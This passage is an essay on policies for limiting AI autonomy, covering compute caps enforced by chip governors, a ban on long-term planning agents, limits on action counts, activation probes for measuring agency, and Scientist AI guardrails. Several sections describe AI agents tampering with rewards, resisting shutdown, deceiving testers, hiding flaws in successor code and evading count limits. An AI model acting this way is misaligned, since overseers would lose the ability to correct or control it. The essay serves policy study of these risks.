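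Two assumptions limit how far this result applies to bounded designs. The first is that buyers pay for safety. If they pay nothing for a limit on autonomy, no company provides it without a rule, so a weak rule has no existing protection to reduce. A weak rule is more likely to backfire with safeguards that customers already want, such as protection against fraudulent invoices. The second is that penalties are strict enough to make companies comply or leave the market, so the model assumes that *pS* already exceeds *G*. If the specialist expected to escape detection, the developer could no longer rely on it to make up the difference.

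### Where the calculations can go wrong

The authority has to choose a sanction without knowing *G*. If autonomy is worth $2 billion to the company in the first example, a sanction of $7.5 billion deters the company at any detection rate above 27%. If autonomy is worth $6 billion, the rate has to exceed 80%, and if it is worth more than $7.5 billion, no detection rate is high enough. The evidence on coding agents leaves about as much room for error, since developers lose roughly 12% of their commits without unsupervised agents and 51% without any agents. The company knows more about its own gain, but it has a reason to exaggerate that gain when arguing against the rule and to understate it when legislators are setting the fine. An authority could instead set the sanction at a multiple of the company's gain. At a detection rate of 50%, the multiple would have to be more than two, and someone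 would still have to measure the gain.

The gain from breaking a rule is harder to offset when a single winner takes the prize. In the two-team race, the expected sanction had to exceed about 4% of the prize. If the prize were worth $300 billion, that would be about $13 billion, and with five teams about $48 billion. A fine based on last year's turnover is unlikely to be that large. It is unclear how often markets have a single winner. Several vendors can sell invoice software at once, for example, and one that releases a feature six months late loses some sales but stays in business. Enmity is lower where companies can share in one another's success, and in the third row of the race table, halving enmity removes the risk entirely when nobody knows any team's capability.

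Companies may also misjudge the risks. The compliance condition depends on the detection rate managers expect. If they expect 20% when the true rate is 60%, they treat a $7.5 billion sanction as an expected loss of $1.5 billion and break the rule. A few well-publicised penalties might correct them, but the EU has not yet imposed any under its general-purpose AI rules. Managers can also misjudge the danger of their own systems. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, every team knows exactly how much risk it is taking, and fear of disaster holds it back. A team that wrongly thought its system safe would lack that restraint. A fine for unapproved payments would still affect its decision, because the company would owe the money whether or not its managers believed the payments were dangerous.

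Deterrence works less well when a company doesn't know it is breaking a rule, and Virkkunen's remark about agents suggests this can happen. Article 101 covers negligence as well as intent, so companies still have some reason to find out what their agents are doing.

A rule may also hold because it suits the largest companies. A compliance programme that costs $20 million a year takes 0.04% of revenue at a company with annual revenue of $50 billion, and 20% at one with $100 million. If small rivals leave the market, the survivors gain their customers, which has the same effect as a larger *B*. This makes the rule easier to sustain and, in most versions of the race model, having fewer teams also lowers the risk of disaster. But less competition may also raise the price customers pay for invoice software.

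Laufer and colleagues suggest that large companies may call for regulation because it lets them rely on their business partners to invest in safety, a more favourable motive than keeping competitors out. Their model contains only one general-purpose developer, so it can't be used to tell the two motives apart.

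## Compute caps that leave AI tools legal

In *Keep the Future Human*, published in March 2025, Aguirre proposes that governments cap the computation that goes into AI, regulate one dangerous kind of system very strictly and leave most other AI legal. His scheme depends less on fines, which are hard to set when an authority doesn't know what a company gains by breaking a rule. Instead, the chips running the largest AI systems would stop working without permission.

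### Three properties

Aguirre sorts systems by autonomy, generality and intelligence. A system is strong in autonomy if it can carry out complex real-world actions or tasks with many steps without much human oversight, or if someone could easily modify it to do so. It is strong in generality if it can handle a wide range of tasks, including some that nobody trained it for. It is strong in intelligence if it matches human experts at the tasks it does best or, for a general system, across a broad range of tasks. By these tests, a self-driving car is strong only in autonomy, OpenAI's GPT-4 only in generality, and AlphaFold, DeepMind's program for predicting protein shapes, only in intelligence.

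He argues that the danger comes from combining all three at or above the level of top human experts, which he calls artificial general intelligence (AGI). Such a system could replace people wholesale and design better versions of itself until it became a superintelligence, more capable than all human experts together. A system that lacks at least one of the properties can still do harm, but he thinks people can probably keep it under control. His rules therefore get stricter as a system has more of the properties. In the table, a safety case is a documented argument that a system's risks are acceptably low.

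| Tier | System | Needed before training | Needed before release |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Weak in all three | Nothing | Nothing |
| 1 | Strong in one | Nothing | Possibly a safety case, depending on risk and use |
| 2 | Strong in two | Registration | Approved safety case and independent audits |
| 3 | Strong in all three | Approval of a safety and security plan | Safety case that guarantees bounded risk, control and a kill switch nobody can remove |
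| 4 | Above either compute cap | Prohibited | Prohibited |

Only tier 4 is an outright ban. But Aguirre says nobody can yet give the guarantees that tier 3 requires, so for now tier 3 would work much like a ban too.

The scheme would do little to preserve the approval step in the accounts department. If a vendor let its invoice software pay suppliers without a clerk's approval, the software would move only from tier 0 to tier 1, because it would still be narrow, and the vendor would need a safety case at most. A rival that kept the clerk would get no protection against competition from that vendor, though both would get some against a general agent able to run the whole department unsupervised.

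### Counting the computation

Aguirre measures computation in floating-point operations (FLOP), each a single addition or multiplication. He counts the FLOP used to train a model and measures the FLOP per second it performs when people use it.

The count covers every computation that could have changed the result. If a developer trains a small model on the answers of a large one, the small model's total includes the large one's training. The computation behind AI-written text also counts towards whatever uses that text next, until a person significantly changes it. Models that a developer trains and then discards on human judgement don't count, so a laboratory's research could use far more computation than the limit, as long as no single model it kept exceeded that limit.

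| | Training (FLOP) | Running (FLOP per second) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, for comparison | About 2 × 10²⁵ | About 3 × 10¹⁵ to keep up with human thought |
| Developer must report above | 10²⁵ | 10¹⁸ |
| Highest possible limit for the small-system exemption | 10²⁶ | 10¹⁹ |
| Hard cap | 10²⁷ | 10²⁰ |

The training cap is about 50 times GPT-4's training compute, and higher than that of any system that existed when Aguirre wrote. The running cap would allow roughly 33,000 linked copies of the original GPT-4, each running at the speed of human thought. He estimates that about 1,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, or $5 million worth of its newer B200s, reach the reporting threshold. The running cap is a hundred times higher, or about 100,000 H100s.

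A standards body such as America's National Institute of Standards and Technology would write the counting rules. Developers would at first make good-faith estimates every quarter, and later have to attach a cryptographically verified total to each output. The exemption in the table would spare small systems the stricter liability that Aguirre wants for systems strong in all three properties. Narrow, weak and passive systems could also claim the exemption.

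### Enforcement through law and chips

In Aguirre's worked example, the US government first asks companies to stop any training run that might exceed 10²⁷ FLOP. The request covers companies that are based in the US, do business there or use chips made there. Within about a year, companies must register all runs above 10²⁵ FLOP, and chipmakers must build controls into their hardware and the software that drives it. A tightly connected cluster capable of 10¹⁸ FLOP per second then needs regular permission from a remote "governor", by default the company that sold the chips. An international agreement and inspection agency follow.

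Each chip holds a secret cryptographic key that it uses to sign messages, so the governor can identify the chip. Phone makers already use similar hardware to disable stolen phones. The governor can also check where a chip is, because no signal travels faster than light. If a signed reply comes back within two milliseconds, the chip is at most 300 kilometres away.

Each permission covers a limited amount of computation, and the chip stops when that runs out. The governor can shut a system down just by withholding the next permission. It could also limit the size of a cluster by restricting which chips may connect to each other.

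A chip that stops at the compute limit keeps a company from exceeding it, so fines matter mainly for companies that hide chips or tamper with them.

Prevention matters here because the gain may be enormous. Anthony Aguirre directs the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the risks of advanced AI. In the institute's podcast interview *Keep the Future Human (with Anthony Aguirre)* (2025), he argued that AI companies are less interested in selling $20 subscriptions than in replacing workers. If a system could do the job of a software engineer who earns $150,000 or more, its maker could charge $20,000 for it. Much of the $100 trillion world economy is labour, so even a small share of that market would be very valuable.

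The plan assumes the supply of AI chips remains concentrated. One Dutch company, ASML, makes the machines needed to produce them, the Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures most of them, and Nvidia and a few others design them. A government would therefore need cooperation from only a handful of companies. Aguirre says that existing chips already have the features for a first version, but that a robust system would need changes to later generations. Until then, the government would have to get owners to install new software on chips they had already bought. He describes phone security as generally good, but a laboratory that stood to gain billions could spend much more on defeating similar security on its chips than a thief would spend on breaking into a phone.

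Privacy and accurate counting are also hard to combine. In the Future of Life Institute interview, Aguirre said that a regulator could learn where a chip is and how much it computes without learning what it computes. But an accurate total depends on what the chips computed. If one cluster trains a model on text that another cluster's model wrote, the two totals should be added together, and a regulator could not tell this from the amount of computation alone. Attested training, a technique the essay mentions, could reveal the connection because the hardware produces proof of the code, data and computation behind a model. Without it, regulators would have to rely on what developers told them.

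Finally, the plan relies on governments to act, because Aguirre does not expect companies to. When the Future of Life Institute asked them in 2023 to pause for six months, none did. He calls political will the key missing ingredient and thinks creating it will probably take either an intense public campaign or a serious AI disaster.

He doesn't seem to have changed the plan since. The campaign site Keep the Future Human, which also announces his later essay *Control Inversion*, lists the same four measures: oversight of computation, caps, stricter liability and tiered safety standards. The institute has also run a petition to halt the development of superintelligence. It defines superintelligence as technology that can significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks, according to CBS News' *Humans are "close to being outsmarted" by superintelligence, AI expert says*.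 A chip can't measure that, so a government that agreed to the halt would still need something countable, such as computation, to enforce it.

Some politicians now want more than oversight. Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow* reports that Yassamin Ansari, a Democratic member of Congress, called in late 2026 for a pause in advanced AI development and a ban on superintelligence. Such a call is still far from a statute that sets numerical limits.

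### What people would give up

AlphaFold best supports Aguirre's view that people would lose little by stopping at tools. According to Aguirre, it used about a hundred-thousandth of GPT-4's computation, or about five million times less than the training cap. A developer could also use half the computation the cap allows to train a general model and the other half to make that model superhuman in one field. Aguirre quotes the economist Michael Webb, formerly of DeepMind, who thinks that models of GPT-4's size could drive 20 or 30 years of "incredible economic growth" even if nobody trained a bigger one.

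He expects the AI industry to stay large under the caps, because companies would spend their money improving and specialising smaller models. Workers might even be better off than without caps. He cites modelling by the economist Anton Korinek and collaborators in which wages rise as AI takes over parts of jobs, then collapse once it takes over too many. Stopping short of AGI would keep the productivity gain and avoid the collapse in wages.

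In the Future of Life Institute interview, he gave a rough figure for the medical delay, saying that people could wait "five or 10 years" for a cure for cancer.

This is thin evidence for a claim about the whole economy. AlphaFold is very valuable and needed little computation, but other valuable systems may need much more. Webb's figure is a forecast, and Aguirre's five or ten years is a guess.

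*The Misguided Panic About Superintelligence*, an article in Persuasion opposing bans on superintelligence, warns that hampering AI could block tools, such as a universal vaccine, that people need against other threats. It replies to Andrea Miotti, who campaigns for an international treaty, but the objection also applies to Aguirre's caps. The strength of this objection depends on what kind of system could design the vaccine. The caps would do little harm if a specialised biology model could do it, but if it took years of research by a general system working on its own, many people could die because of the delay.

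The caps could also make bounded designs more competitive. Aguirre favours systems built from several smaller parts, including ordinary software, whose work people can follow. He accepts that these may take more engineering than one huge network, but argues that a compute cap makes them the practical choice. Rivals couldn't legally build the biggest networks, so a modular system would only have to compete with systems under the cap.

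### Where computation is a poor guide

Aguirre accepts that computation is only a proxy for capability, which is a proxy for risk. He writes that unless a cap is quite low, it is unlikely to prevent an AGI powerful enough to disrupt society. Training computation is also a poor measure of autonomy, because a developer can turn a language model into an agent by adding a simple program, without any more training.

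He therefore uses the caps to prevent a runaway to superintelligence, and the tiers and liability to deal with autonomy. But the tiers are much harder to enforce, because chips can't measure autonomy. A regulator would have to decide whether someone could "easily" make a model act on its own. If adding a simple program counts as easy, almost every expert-level general model belongs in tier 3, including those sold only to answer questions. If it doesn't, a developer could sell the model in tier 2 and leave customers to get the program elsewhere.

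A limit on training is weaker when models can reason at run time. Models such as OpenAI's o3 give better answers when they compute for longer before replying, so a developer can raise a model's ability after training ends. In the Future of Life Institute interview, Aguirre said this makes the task only a little more complicated, since a government can also limit how models are run. The essay estimates that o3 used between 10²¹ and 10²² FLOP on each puzzle in an abstract reasoning test, where a competent person could solve a puzzle in 10 to 100 seconds. To match that speed, o3 would have needed about 10²⁰ FLOP per second, which is the cap on running models.

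A limit on speed still allows a system to spend longer on a task. The essay's main text partly addresses this by applying the 10²⁷-operation limit to all the computation behind an output, including computation at run time, although the worked example applies it only to training. Even under the broader limit, a system could run at the maximum rate for almost four months before reaching 10²⁷ operations. At a hundredth of that rate, it could run for more than 30 years, so the limit would hardly constrain most long tasks.

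The caps also apply to large systems that are not agents. A passive system can avoid the stricter liability, but it can't exceed 10²⁷ FLOP. Bengio and colleagues' Scientist AI, which was meant to replace agents, would be illegal if it needed more compute than that to give good probabilities.

Aguirre includes such systems because pushing one of the three properties very hard tends to raise the others. It may therefore be difficult to build an extremely general and capable system that nobody can easily make autonomous. He suggests training models with a limited ability to plan, or systems that avoid questions about what to do. If either approach proved reliable, the cap would exclude safe systems for no benefit.

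Some small systems are dangerous too. Aguirre would put an expert virology model in a higher tier even if it were narrow and passive, judging it by its use rather than its size or its three properties. Better algorithms will also make smaller systems more capable over time, although he said on the Future of Life Institute podcast that he doubts anyone could match GPT-4 with a thousandth of its computation.

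### When the caps could rise

The international agency in Aguirre's plan could lower the limits to compensate for better algorithms, or raise them once developers could guarantee something like provable safety. He defines a guarantee as a probability of failure together with a reason to believe the number. The best reason would be a mathematical proof, for example that a person can always shut the system down. Aguirre says researchers can currently prove such things only for quite short programs and simple properties, but he hopes AI tools for writing proofs will make this possible for much larger programs.

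He also wants a public decision. In the Future of Life Institute interview, he argued that even perfect control would not be enough, because superhuman systems that obeyed their owners could fight their battles for them. The alternative is a system that acts well without taking orders, but people could not later take back control from it. He would accept that outcome if people around the world chose it with a good understanding of the risks.

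None of these conditions has a date, so the caps could last for decades. They could also end early for reasons unrelated to safety. In the worked example, the United States tells other countries that it may lift its pause if they don't take similar steps. American companies could then exceed the limit even if no one had learned to control the resulting systems.

Lifting the caps after a long wait would be risky because chips would have become cheaper and more plentiful, and developers could suddenly build systems far larger than any they had tested. Since the governor grants computation in increments, it could raise the limit gradually and require new safety evidence before each increase.

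## Legal ceilings on how autonomously AI may act

Chips can count operations but can't detect whether a system is acting on its own, so some researchers want the law to limit autonomy directly. In the United States, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar have proposed a bill that would bar developers from building systems that surpass human cognition and performance. After AI agents broke into the company Hugging Face, an opinion piece in Common Dreams argued that Congress should also limit what agents may do in the real world, and that such limits would be easier to enforce.

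Inspectors can enforce a legal limit on AI autonomy only if the law defines autonomy in terms they can check. Researchers have proposed measuring it by what developers design an agent to do, how many steps the agent takes without human involvement, and signals inside the model.

### Agents that nobody can test safely

The strictest proposal is a ban on long-term planning agents above a certain level of capability, which Cohen, Kolt, Bengio and colleagues (2024) call for in the Science article *Regulating advanced artificial agents*. They define a long-term planning agent as an algorithm that is designed to produce plans and that prefers one plan to another when it expects the first to serve a given goal better over a long period.

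Cohen and colleagues begin their argument with reinforcement learning, which trains an agent by rewarding it for good results. Suppose a company rewards an agent for keeping supplier costs low and withholds the reward when auditors find a problem. An agent that plans only as far as the next invoice gains little by interfering with the auditors, but one that plans years ahead could gain far more by taking control of the reward itself and then preventing anyone from switching it off. Cohen and colleagues argue that other long-term planners have a similar incentive to deceive people and escape their control, because a person who can interrupt a plan is an obstacle to almost any distant goal.

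Michael Cohen explained the assumptions behind this in a podcast interview with the Center for AI Policy, recorded in September 2024. The agent must be at least as good as people at working out how the world behaves, and must seek information when the benefit justifies the effort. It must not rule out that tampering with its reward would be worthwhile, and experimenting with such tampering must not set it back much. It must also have some way to succeed.

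The assumption about tampering is the easiest to question. Cohen accepts that many people would refuse to enter a machine that gave them any experience they chose, and says nobody understands the brain well enough to explain why. Trained agents might resemble people in this respect. Cohen thinks this is unlikely for very capable agents, because their training rewards them for considering every route to a higher reward.

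To learn whether an agent would escape human control, a tester has to give it an opportunity. The agent may take a real opportunity, but if the opportunity is fake, a capable agent may recognise the test and behave well in order to be released. Success with weaker agents doesn't help, because they may have failed to notice the test. In the interview, Cohen said that a testing method could work for years, with hundreds of papers to support it, and still be useless for the first agent able to see through it.

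There is some evidence for both dangers. The incidents the AI Office is examining show that a test environment can fail to contain an agent, although breaking into another company's systems falls far short of taking control of society. The Centre for Future Generations' *Why we should regulate AI before development* refers to early signs that models can tell when someone is testing them.

Developers can learn from a test that an agent is dangerous, but not that it is safe. Cohen and colleagues conclude that the law must stop developers before they build such an agent, rather than rely on them to refuse. This conclusion is strongest for tests that only observe behaviour. It would be considerably weaker if developers could reliably read an agent's intentions from its internal workings, or had a proof about its design.

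### Reporting and control of resources

Regulators cannot measure what an agent can do before it exists. In the Center for AI Policy interview, Cohen suggested listing the abilities an agent would need to escape control, then estimating the computation and kind of training that could produce them. Regulators would then bar developers from using that much computation to build a long-term planner. Cohen gave a very rough threshold, somewhere between 10 to the power of twenty-something and thirty-something FLOP.

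This again uses computation as a proxy for capability, but only for systems that plan over the long term. A Scientist AI that exceeded Aguirre's training cap could remain legal if it did not plan, and so could some agents with short planning horizons. In one of Cohen's designs, an agent works with a person in a sealed room and its task ends before the door opens, so nothing that happens outside can affect its reward. Cohen admits that the isolation would be inconvenient for some commercial uses.

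Cohen and colleagues would back the ban with mandatory reporting and controls on production. Reports would help a regulator identify who has the means to build a prohibited agent, and the controls would restrict access to those means. Inspecting only finished products would be too late, because an agent might escape while its developer was still testing it.

Outsiders know little about how companies build and test agents. The Schwartz Reisman Institute's *AI agents pose new governance challenges* describes this lack of public data and the AI Agent Index, which Noam Kolt co-led to help reduce it. The index covered 67 agents and was the first public database of its kind. A legal duty to report could also cover systems that companies use only internally.

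Cohen would exempt systems that purely imitate people, because a model that imitates an accountant, however well, should be no better at seizing power than an accountant is. But he concedes that imitating people closely may require greater understanding than humans have, and that someone might retrain such a model to use that understanding for a goal of its own. The exemption is also hard to apply to chatbots, which Cohen described in 2024 as a mixture of imitation and weak reinforcement learning. A regulator would have to decide how much reinforcement learning a model could undergo before it lost the exemption.

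### Limiting the number of actions

*AI Agents Should be Regulated Based on the Extent of Their Autonomous Operations* (Osogami, 2025) proposes limiting how many actions an AI agent may take before a person intervenes. Setting such a limit doesn't require judging the agent's goals. Osogami, a researcher at IBM, argues that developers can recognise and exclude individual actions that are plainly dangerous, but can't be as sure of excluding dangerous sequences of thousands or millions of actions that an agent chooses to achieve a goal.

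The simplest version of the rule raises the limit one action at a time. Once there is enough evidence that every sequence of *T* − 1 actions carries very low risk, regulators allow sequences of *T* actions. If the agent hasn't finished after *T* actions, it must consult a person and continue under careful supervision.

Osogami counts actions because no one can observe the state of the whole world. Let *s*₀ be that state when the agent starts, and *a*₀, *a*₁, …, *a*_{T−1} the actions it takes. Together, these determine the probability of each later state. Osogami drops *s*₀ and requires the sequence of actions to be low-risk from any normal starting point. This is stricter than judging each situation separately, but easier to check, since the developer decides which actions are available and the agent can record the ones it takes.

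Osogami suggests counting only operations that affect the outside world, such as instructions to other software or contact with people, and not internal reasoning. For the payables agent, an email to a supplier would count, but the calculations behind its wording would not.

Developers or the companies using an agent would give the regulator three things:

- a list of the actions that the agent may take on its own
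- the maximum number in a row, with an explanation of how they count them
- evidence that shorter sequences are safe

The regulator would then decide whether to approve the agent for deployment. Osogami suggests that the agent could keep its own count and shut down at the limit, with legal penalties for developers and users who break the rules. He accepts that malicious users could still get around the limit.

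Relying on the agent's own count is risky if the agent can alter its software. *Agent-initiated socio-technical reconfiguration* compares such an agent to an office employee who has full administrator access but is permitted to do only everyday tasks. Permissions and monitoring can't guarantee that the agent will stay within its permitted tasks. It would be safer to keep the count in a separate program that controls access to the company's email and bank account.

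Osogami's argument for the limit is theoretical, and he reports no experiments. He acknowledges that the length of an action sequence does not measure risk directly, but argues that longer sequences make more outcomes possible, including dangerous ones. An agent with 100 permitted actions has a million possible sequences of three actions and 10²⁰ sequences of ten. Testing them all would be impossible, so the evidence he asks for would be difficult to gather and would have to come from a small sample.

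The method also does not avoid the testing problem that Cohen and colleagues describe. Osogami himself warns that an agent might behave harmlessly until a date after its release. No one could identify such an agent from years of safe short sequences. The ceiling can still limit how much damage the agent does before a person next reviews its work.

A clerk who approves every request without reading it removes that protection. If an agent must stop for approval after every 20 actions, 99 approvals would let it take 2,000 actions, and if it keeps notes between approvals, it can follow a single plan throughout.

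### Measuring agency inside the model

In *Regulating the Agency of LLM-based Agents*, Boddy and Joseph (2025) propose measuring how strongly the underlying language model tends to act as an agent, rather than counting what the agent does. They divide agency into three traits. Preference rigidity is how consistently a system keeps the same preferences across tasks. Independent operation is how far it proceeds without asking a person for guidance. Goal persistence is how far it keeps pursuing a goal after its first attempts fail. Boddy and Joseph chose the traits that appear most often in research on agency, and they don't claim the list is complete.

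The proposal treats agency as separate from intelligence. Most tests of agents measure how many tasks an agent completes, which depends on both. A very capable model could therefore be legal if its agency stayed low, while a less capable but more stubborn one might exceed the ceiling.

The proposed measurement uses a language model's activations, the numbers it calculates as it processes text. Researchers would record these during tasks that show different degrees of a trait, such as persistence. They would then train a probe, a simple formula that converts the activations into a score for that trait.

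A second probe would let software change the score while the model runs. This probe identifies a direction *v* along which changing the activations *h* makes the model more or less persistent. The software replaces *h* with *h* + α*v* and adjusts α until the first probe gives the desired score on a scale from −1 to 1. Boddy and Joseph call this control an "agency slider".

With such a scale, a regulator could set different limits for different uses. Boddy and Joseph suggest that an agent in critical infrastructure might have little independence but high persistence, to make it reliable. A research assistant could have more independence, provided its preferences were flexible enough for users to redirect it. There would also be a hard ceiling above these limits, and developers could not continue developing or deploy a system that exceeded it. Boddy and Joseph compare this ceiling to emission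 standards and limits on nuclear material but don't suggest a number for it.

Boddy and Joseph's evidence is indirect. Yida Chen and colleagues (2024) had used similar probes to read and change a chatbot's assumptions about its user's age, gender, education and social status. Boddy and Joseph have not yet shown that the technique works for agency, and say it needs testing on different kinds of agent. Persistence may be harder to capture than a user's age because it appears over many steps.

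If the probes did work, they could help detect agents that behave well only during tests. An agent might conceal its persistence from an observer while its activations still revealed it. But researchers would first have to train the probes on examples in which they knew the agent's true level of persistence. If the agent also concealed its persistence in those examples, the probes could learn the wrong signal.

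### A long job, a short command and a loop

Suppose the accounts department wants software to convert ten million old invoices to a new file format. Cohen and colleagues' ban should not affect it, because converting files does not require long-term planning. A limit on actions would stop the job almost immediately if every conversion counted. The vendor could avoid this by working on a copy of the files and leaving those changes out of the count, or by counting the whole batch as one action. The regulator would then have to make sure no batch contained anything harmful. If a language model did the conversions, its probe scores might be high, since it would work for days without asking questions and try again after every error. A regulator with discretion could permit high scores for a low-risk use, but a hard ceiling would not allow that exception.

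The opposite case is a single command that deletes the company's ledger and all its backups. A system with no long-term goals can run it, so the ban on planners wouldn't prevent this. A model with very low agency might also run it because someone told it to. Osogami's scheme would probably still prevent it, even though it is only one action, because the developer must exclude actions that are dangerous on their own from the permitted list.

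A list of permitted actions that includes "run any command" defeats this protection. Osogami says that an agent is not ready for deployment if its possible actions are too open-ended for anyone to check. A strict reading of that standard would exclude many coding agents, which are useful largely because they can run whatever code they write. Developers could then lose nearly as many commits as they would without any agents, which is 51%.

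In the third case, a second program carries out whatever a tool recommends for lowering supplier costs, then prompts it for the next step. The tool's developer may never know that somebody has connected the two. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge the same loop, with a user in place of the second program, as a weakness of Scientist AI.

Cohen and colleagues' definition might cover the combined system, since the system produces and follows plans. But a regulator who monitored training could easily miss it, because connecting the model to the other program requires no training. Probes could also miss it, because the model might show little persistence in any one answer, while the persistence comes from the other program asking again.

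Counting actions works better here, as long as the count covers the whole system. For several agents working together, Osogami replaces the sequence with an action graph, which records how one agent's actions lead to another's. The limit then applies to the total number of actions in the graph. A central program can keep this count, or the agents can report their actions to one another. Osogami has no solution for agents that end up cooperating by chance. The law would also have to make someone responsible for the total, because if two companies each reported only their own half, both could stay under the limit while the combined system exceeded it.

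The Carnegie Endowment (2025), an American think tank, considers individual models a poor target for regulation because powerful systems now combine several models with other software. According to the Centre for Future Generations, OpenAI and Google DeepMind both found that this other software can give a model dangerous abilities, including deception and offensive hacking.

The Carnegie Endowment proposes regulating the large companies that develop the most powerful AI systems, much as the United States regulates banks and insurers. This could cover a developer that assembled tools into an agent in-house, but it would be less useful against a small customer who bought a lawful tool and wrote their own program to turn it into an agent.

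### Costs and conditions for raising the ceiling

Each proposal depends on public authorities, but they differ in what they ask people to give up and when the restriction could end.

| Proposal | Who enforces it | Cost its supporters accept | When the ceiling could rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cohen and colleagues | Governments, through a ban, reporting and control of resources | Some harmless agents remain illegal | When someone can verify that an advanced planner is safe |
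| Osogami | A regulator that approves deployment, with penalties for violations | Autonomy expands more slowly | When evidence shows that shorter sequences carry very low risk |
| Boddy and Joseph | Regulators that require tests and set limits | Users get only some of the benefits of agents | No condition given |

None of them estimates the cost in money. In the Center for AI Policy interview, Cohen said some of the planners people could in theory build would be "magnificent", but that nobody yet knows how to tell them from dangerous ones. He expects that with better research, the ban would catch fewer harmless systems. For other countries, he suggests treaties with verification or restrictions on access to the necessary resources.

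The Centre for Future Generations' *Policy Recommendations for the South Korea AI Safety Summit* supports banning planning agents until developers know how to make them understandable, transparent and fully controllable. It maintains that a ban would not undermine the agents' future benefits, which is true only if developers eventually meet that condition.

Osogami intends autonomy to expand more slowly so that people have time to notice and correct mistakes. Users would be interrupted less often as the limit rose. A job of 200 counted actions needs nine interruptions with a limit of 20, but only one with a limit of 100.

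How quickly the limit could rise depends on the size of each increase. If regulators needed a month of evidence for every additional action, moving from 100 actions to 1,000 would take 75 years. If they raised the limit by 10% a month, it would take just over two years. On the faster schedule, regulators would have to assume more with each increase, since by the end they would be adding nearly 100 actions at once.

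Road transport offers a partial precedent. *Artificial Intelligence Crime* describes areas where Germany relaxed its rules so that companies could test self-driving cars, provided the cars stayed below a certain level of autonomy. The tests were meant to provide evidence for later decisions. But a car that crashes does limited damage and usually leaves evidence of what went wrong, so regulators can tighten the rules afterwards. If an AI agent took control away from people, as Cohen and colleagues fear, regulators might have no chance to lower the ceiling.

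## Scientist AI and the claim that a useful alternative makes agreement easier

Under a legal limit on AI autonomy, people would give up the benefits of autonomous agents. If a safer kind of AI could provide most of those benefits, companies and governments would lose less by accepting the limit. Bengio and colleagues hope Scientist AI will make agreement easier in this way, although most of their 2025 paper is about the design rather than the politics.

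### The design and its uses

Scientist AI has two parts. A world model generates theories that could explain the data and gives more weight to those that are short and fit the data well. An inference machine answers questions by averaging over the theories. Suppose a supplier emails new bank details. The supplier may have changed banks, or a fraudster may have taken over its email account. If the world model gives the change of banks a weight of 90% and the fraud 10%, the inference machine reports a 10% chance that the payment will go to the fraudster. Bengio and colleagues warn that ordinary training often leads a network to settle on one explanation when several are plausible, and such a network might report no risk.

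The design also distinguishes "someone wrote X" from "X is true". The email proves only that somebody wrote that the details had changed. A model that learns to continue human text may imitate human language and goals, including motives for lying. Bengio and colleagues want to avoid this by training the system to explain what people write. The system also keeps no memory between questions, so it has no record of its earlier answers to build a plan on.

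Scientist AI has three proposed uses. One is scientific research, where the system would suggest theories and identify the experiments most likely to tell them apart. People would run the experiments and add the results to the system's data. Versions limited to one field might be enough for much of this work.

The system could also act as a guardrail, estimating the probability that an agent's next action will cause harm so that other software can block it. It could also help researchers find out whether a safe superintelligent agent is possible and how to build one. Bengio and colleagues think it would be dangerous to give that job to an untrusted agent, which might hide a flaw in its successor's code.

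### From safe benefits to an agreement

Bengio and colleagues think only global coordination can end the race for profit and military advantage, which favours more autonomous AI. They hope countries will find it easier to agree on rules against the worst risks if people can get many of AI's benefits safely.

They argue for the earlier steps using game theory and the example of the Cuban Missile Crisis, when two governments risked a war that both would have lost. They also give technical reasons for thinking that science does not need agents. They offer the last step only as a hope, without citing a case in which a safe substitute led rivals to accept a restriction or estimating what share of the benefits Scientist AI could supply.

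The compliance condition suggests why the hope is reasonable. In the earlier example, autonomy added $4 billion to a company's annual profit, and a fine of $1.5 billion could not deter it even if detection were certain. If the company could earn $3 billion of that from products based on Scientist AI, it would gain only $1 billion by breaking the rule. The same fine would then deter it at any detection rate above 67%.

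However, the benefits that only agents can supply may still be very valuable. Bengio and colleagues cite an estimate by the computer scientist Stuart Russell that human-level AI would be worth about $10 quadrillion in today's money. If non-agentic systems could supply 90% of that value, the remaining $1 quadrillion would give companies and countries a strong reason to cheat.

In a war, advantage over the other side is what matters, and shared benefits do not reduce it. A reader made this point in a comment on Robert Wiblin's April 2026 interview with Bengio for 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that gives careers advice. The reader imagined one army whose AI advises on where to aim and another whose AI fires the gun, and expected the second to have the advantage.

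Scientist AI could also make cheating harder to detect, since someone could turn it into an agent without a training run that inspectors could notice. In the example, if this lowered the detection rate from 70% to 50%, the expected fine would fall from $1.05 billion to $750 million, and breaking the rule would be profitable again.

Another reader suggested that Scientist AI might help people agree in a different way. Researchers could ask it how likely a plan for controlling superintelligence is to fail, and a trusted answer of, say, 88.5% might deter them. The reply was that many developers would never ask, and that others would go ahead anyway to beat reckless competitors. A trusted estimate could still help governments that disagree about the size of the risk, but it would not remove the incentive to race.

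One commenter also thought Scientist AI would be more promising if a global ban on superintelligence came first. The ban would then make the safe design viable, whereas Bengio and colleagues hope that a useful safe design will make agreement easier. Their order has a funding problem, because someone must pay to build a useful Scientist AI while investors can still back unrestricted agents.

### Checking agents instead of replacing them

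The guardrail is a partial answer to that problem, since companies that sell agents might buy it before any agreement exists. When an agent proposes a payment, the guardrail estimates the chance that the payment would violate at least one of several plausible interpretations of the company's safety rules. Other software blocks the payment if the estimate is too high.

The performance penalty then consists of the cost of checking and the value of useful actions that the guardrail blocks by mistake. If each check costs *c*, each action is worth *v* and the guardrail wrongly blocks a share *b* of actions, the average penalty per action is *c* + *bv*. Giving up agents altogether would lose *v* per action.

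Suppose an agent saves a company $2 on each invoice. Each guardrail check costs 10 cents, and the guardrail wrongly sends 2% of invoices to a clerk, which loses the saving on those. The guardrail then costs an average of 14 cents an invoice, or 7% of the $2 the company would lose without the agent. The check can also get faster as computers improve, unlike a clerk's approval.

The penalty could be much larger in practice. Bengio and colleagues require the guardrail to be at least as capable as the agent it checks, since a more capable agent might find a way around it. If checking used as much computing as the agent's own work, and cost 50 cents an invoice, the penalty would rise to 54 cents, or 27% of the saving.

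False alarms also accumulate over long jobs. A guardrail that wrongly blocks 1% of actions has a 63% chance of interrupting a job of 100 actions at least once, if the errors are independent. A company can reduce the interruptions by raising the level of risk at which the guardrail blocks an action, and its rivals will then feel pressure to do the same. Requiring companies to install a guardrail would therefore achieve little unless regulators also set that level.

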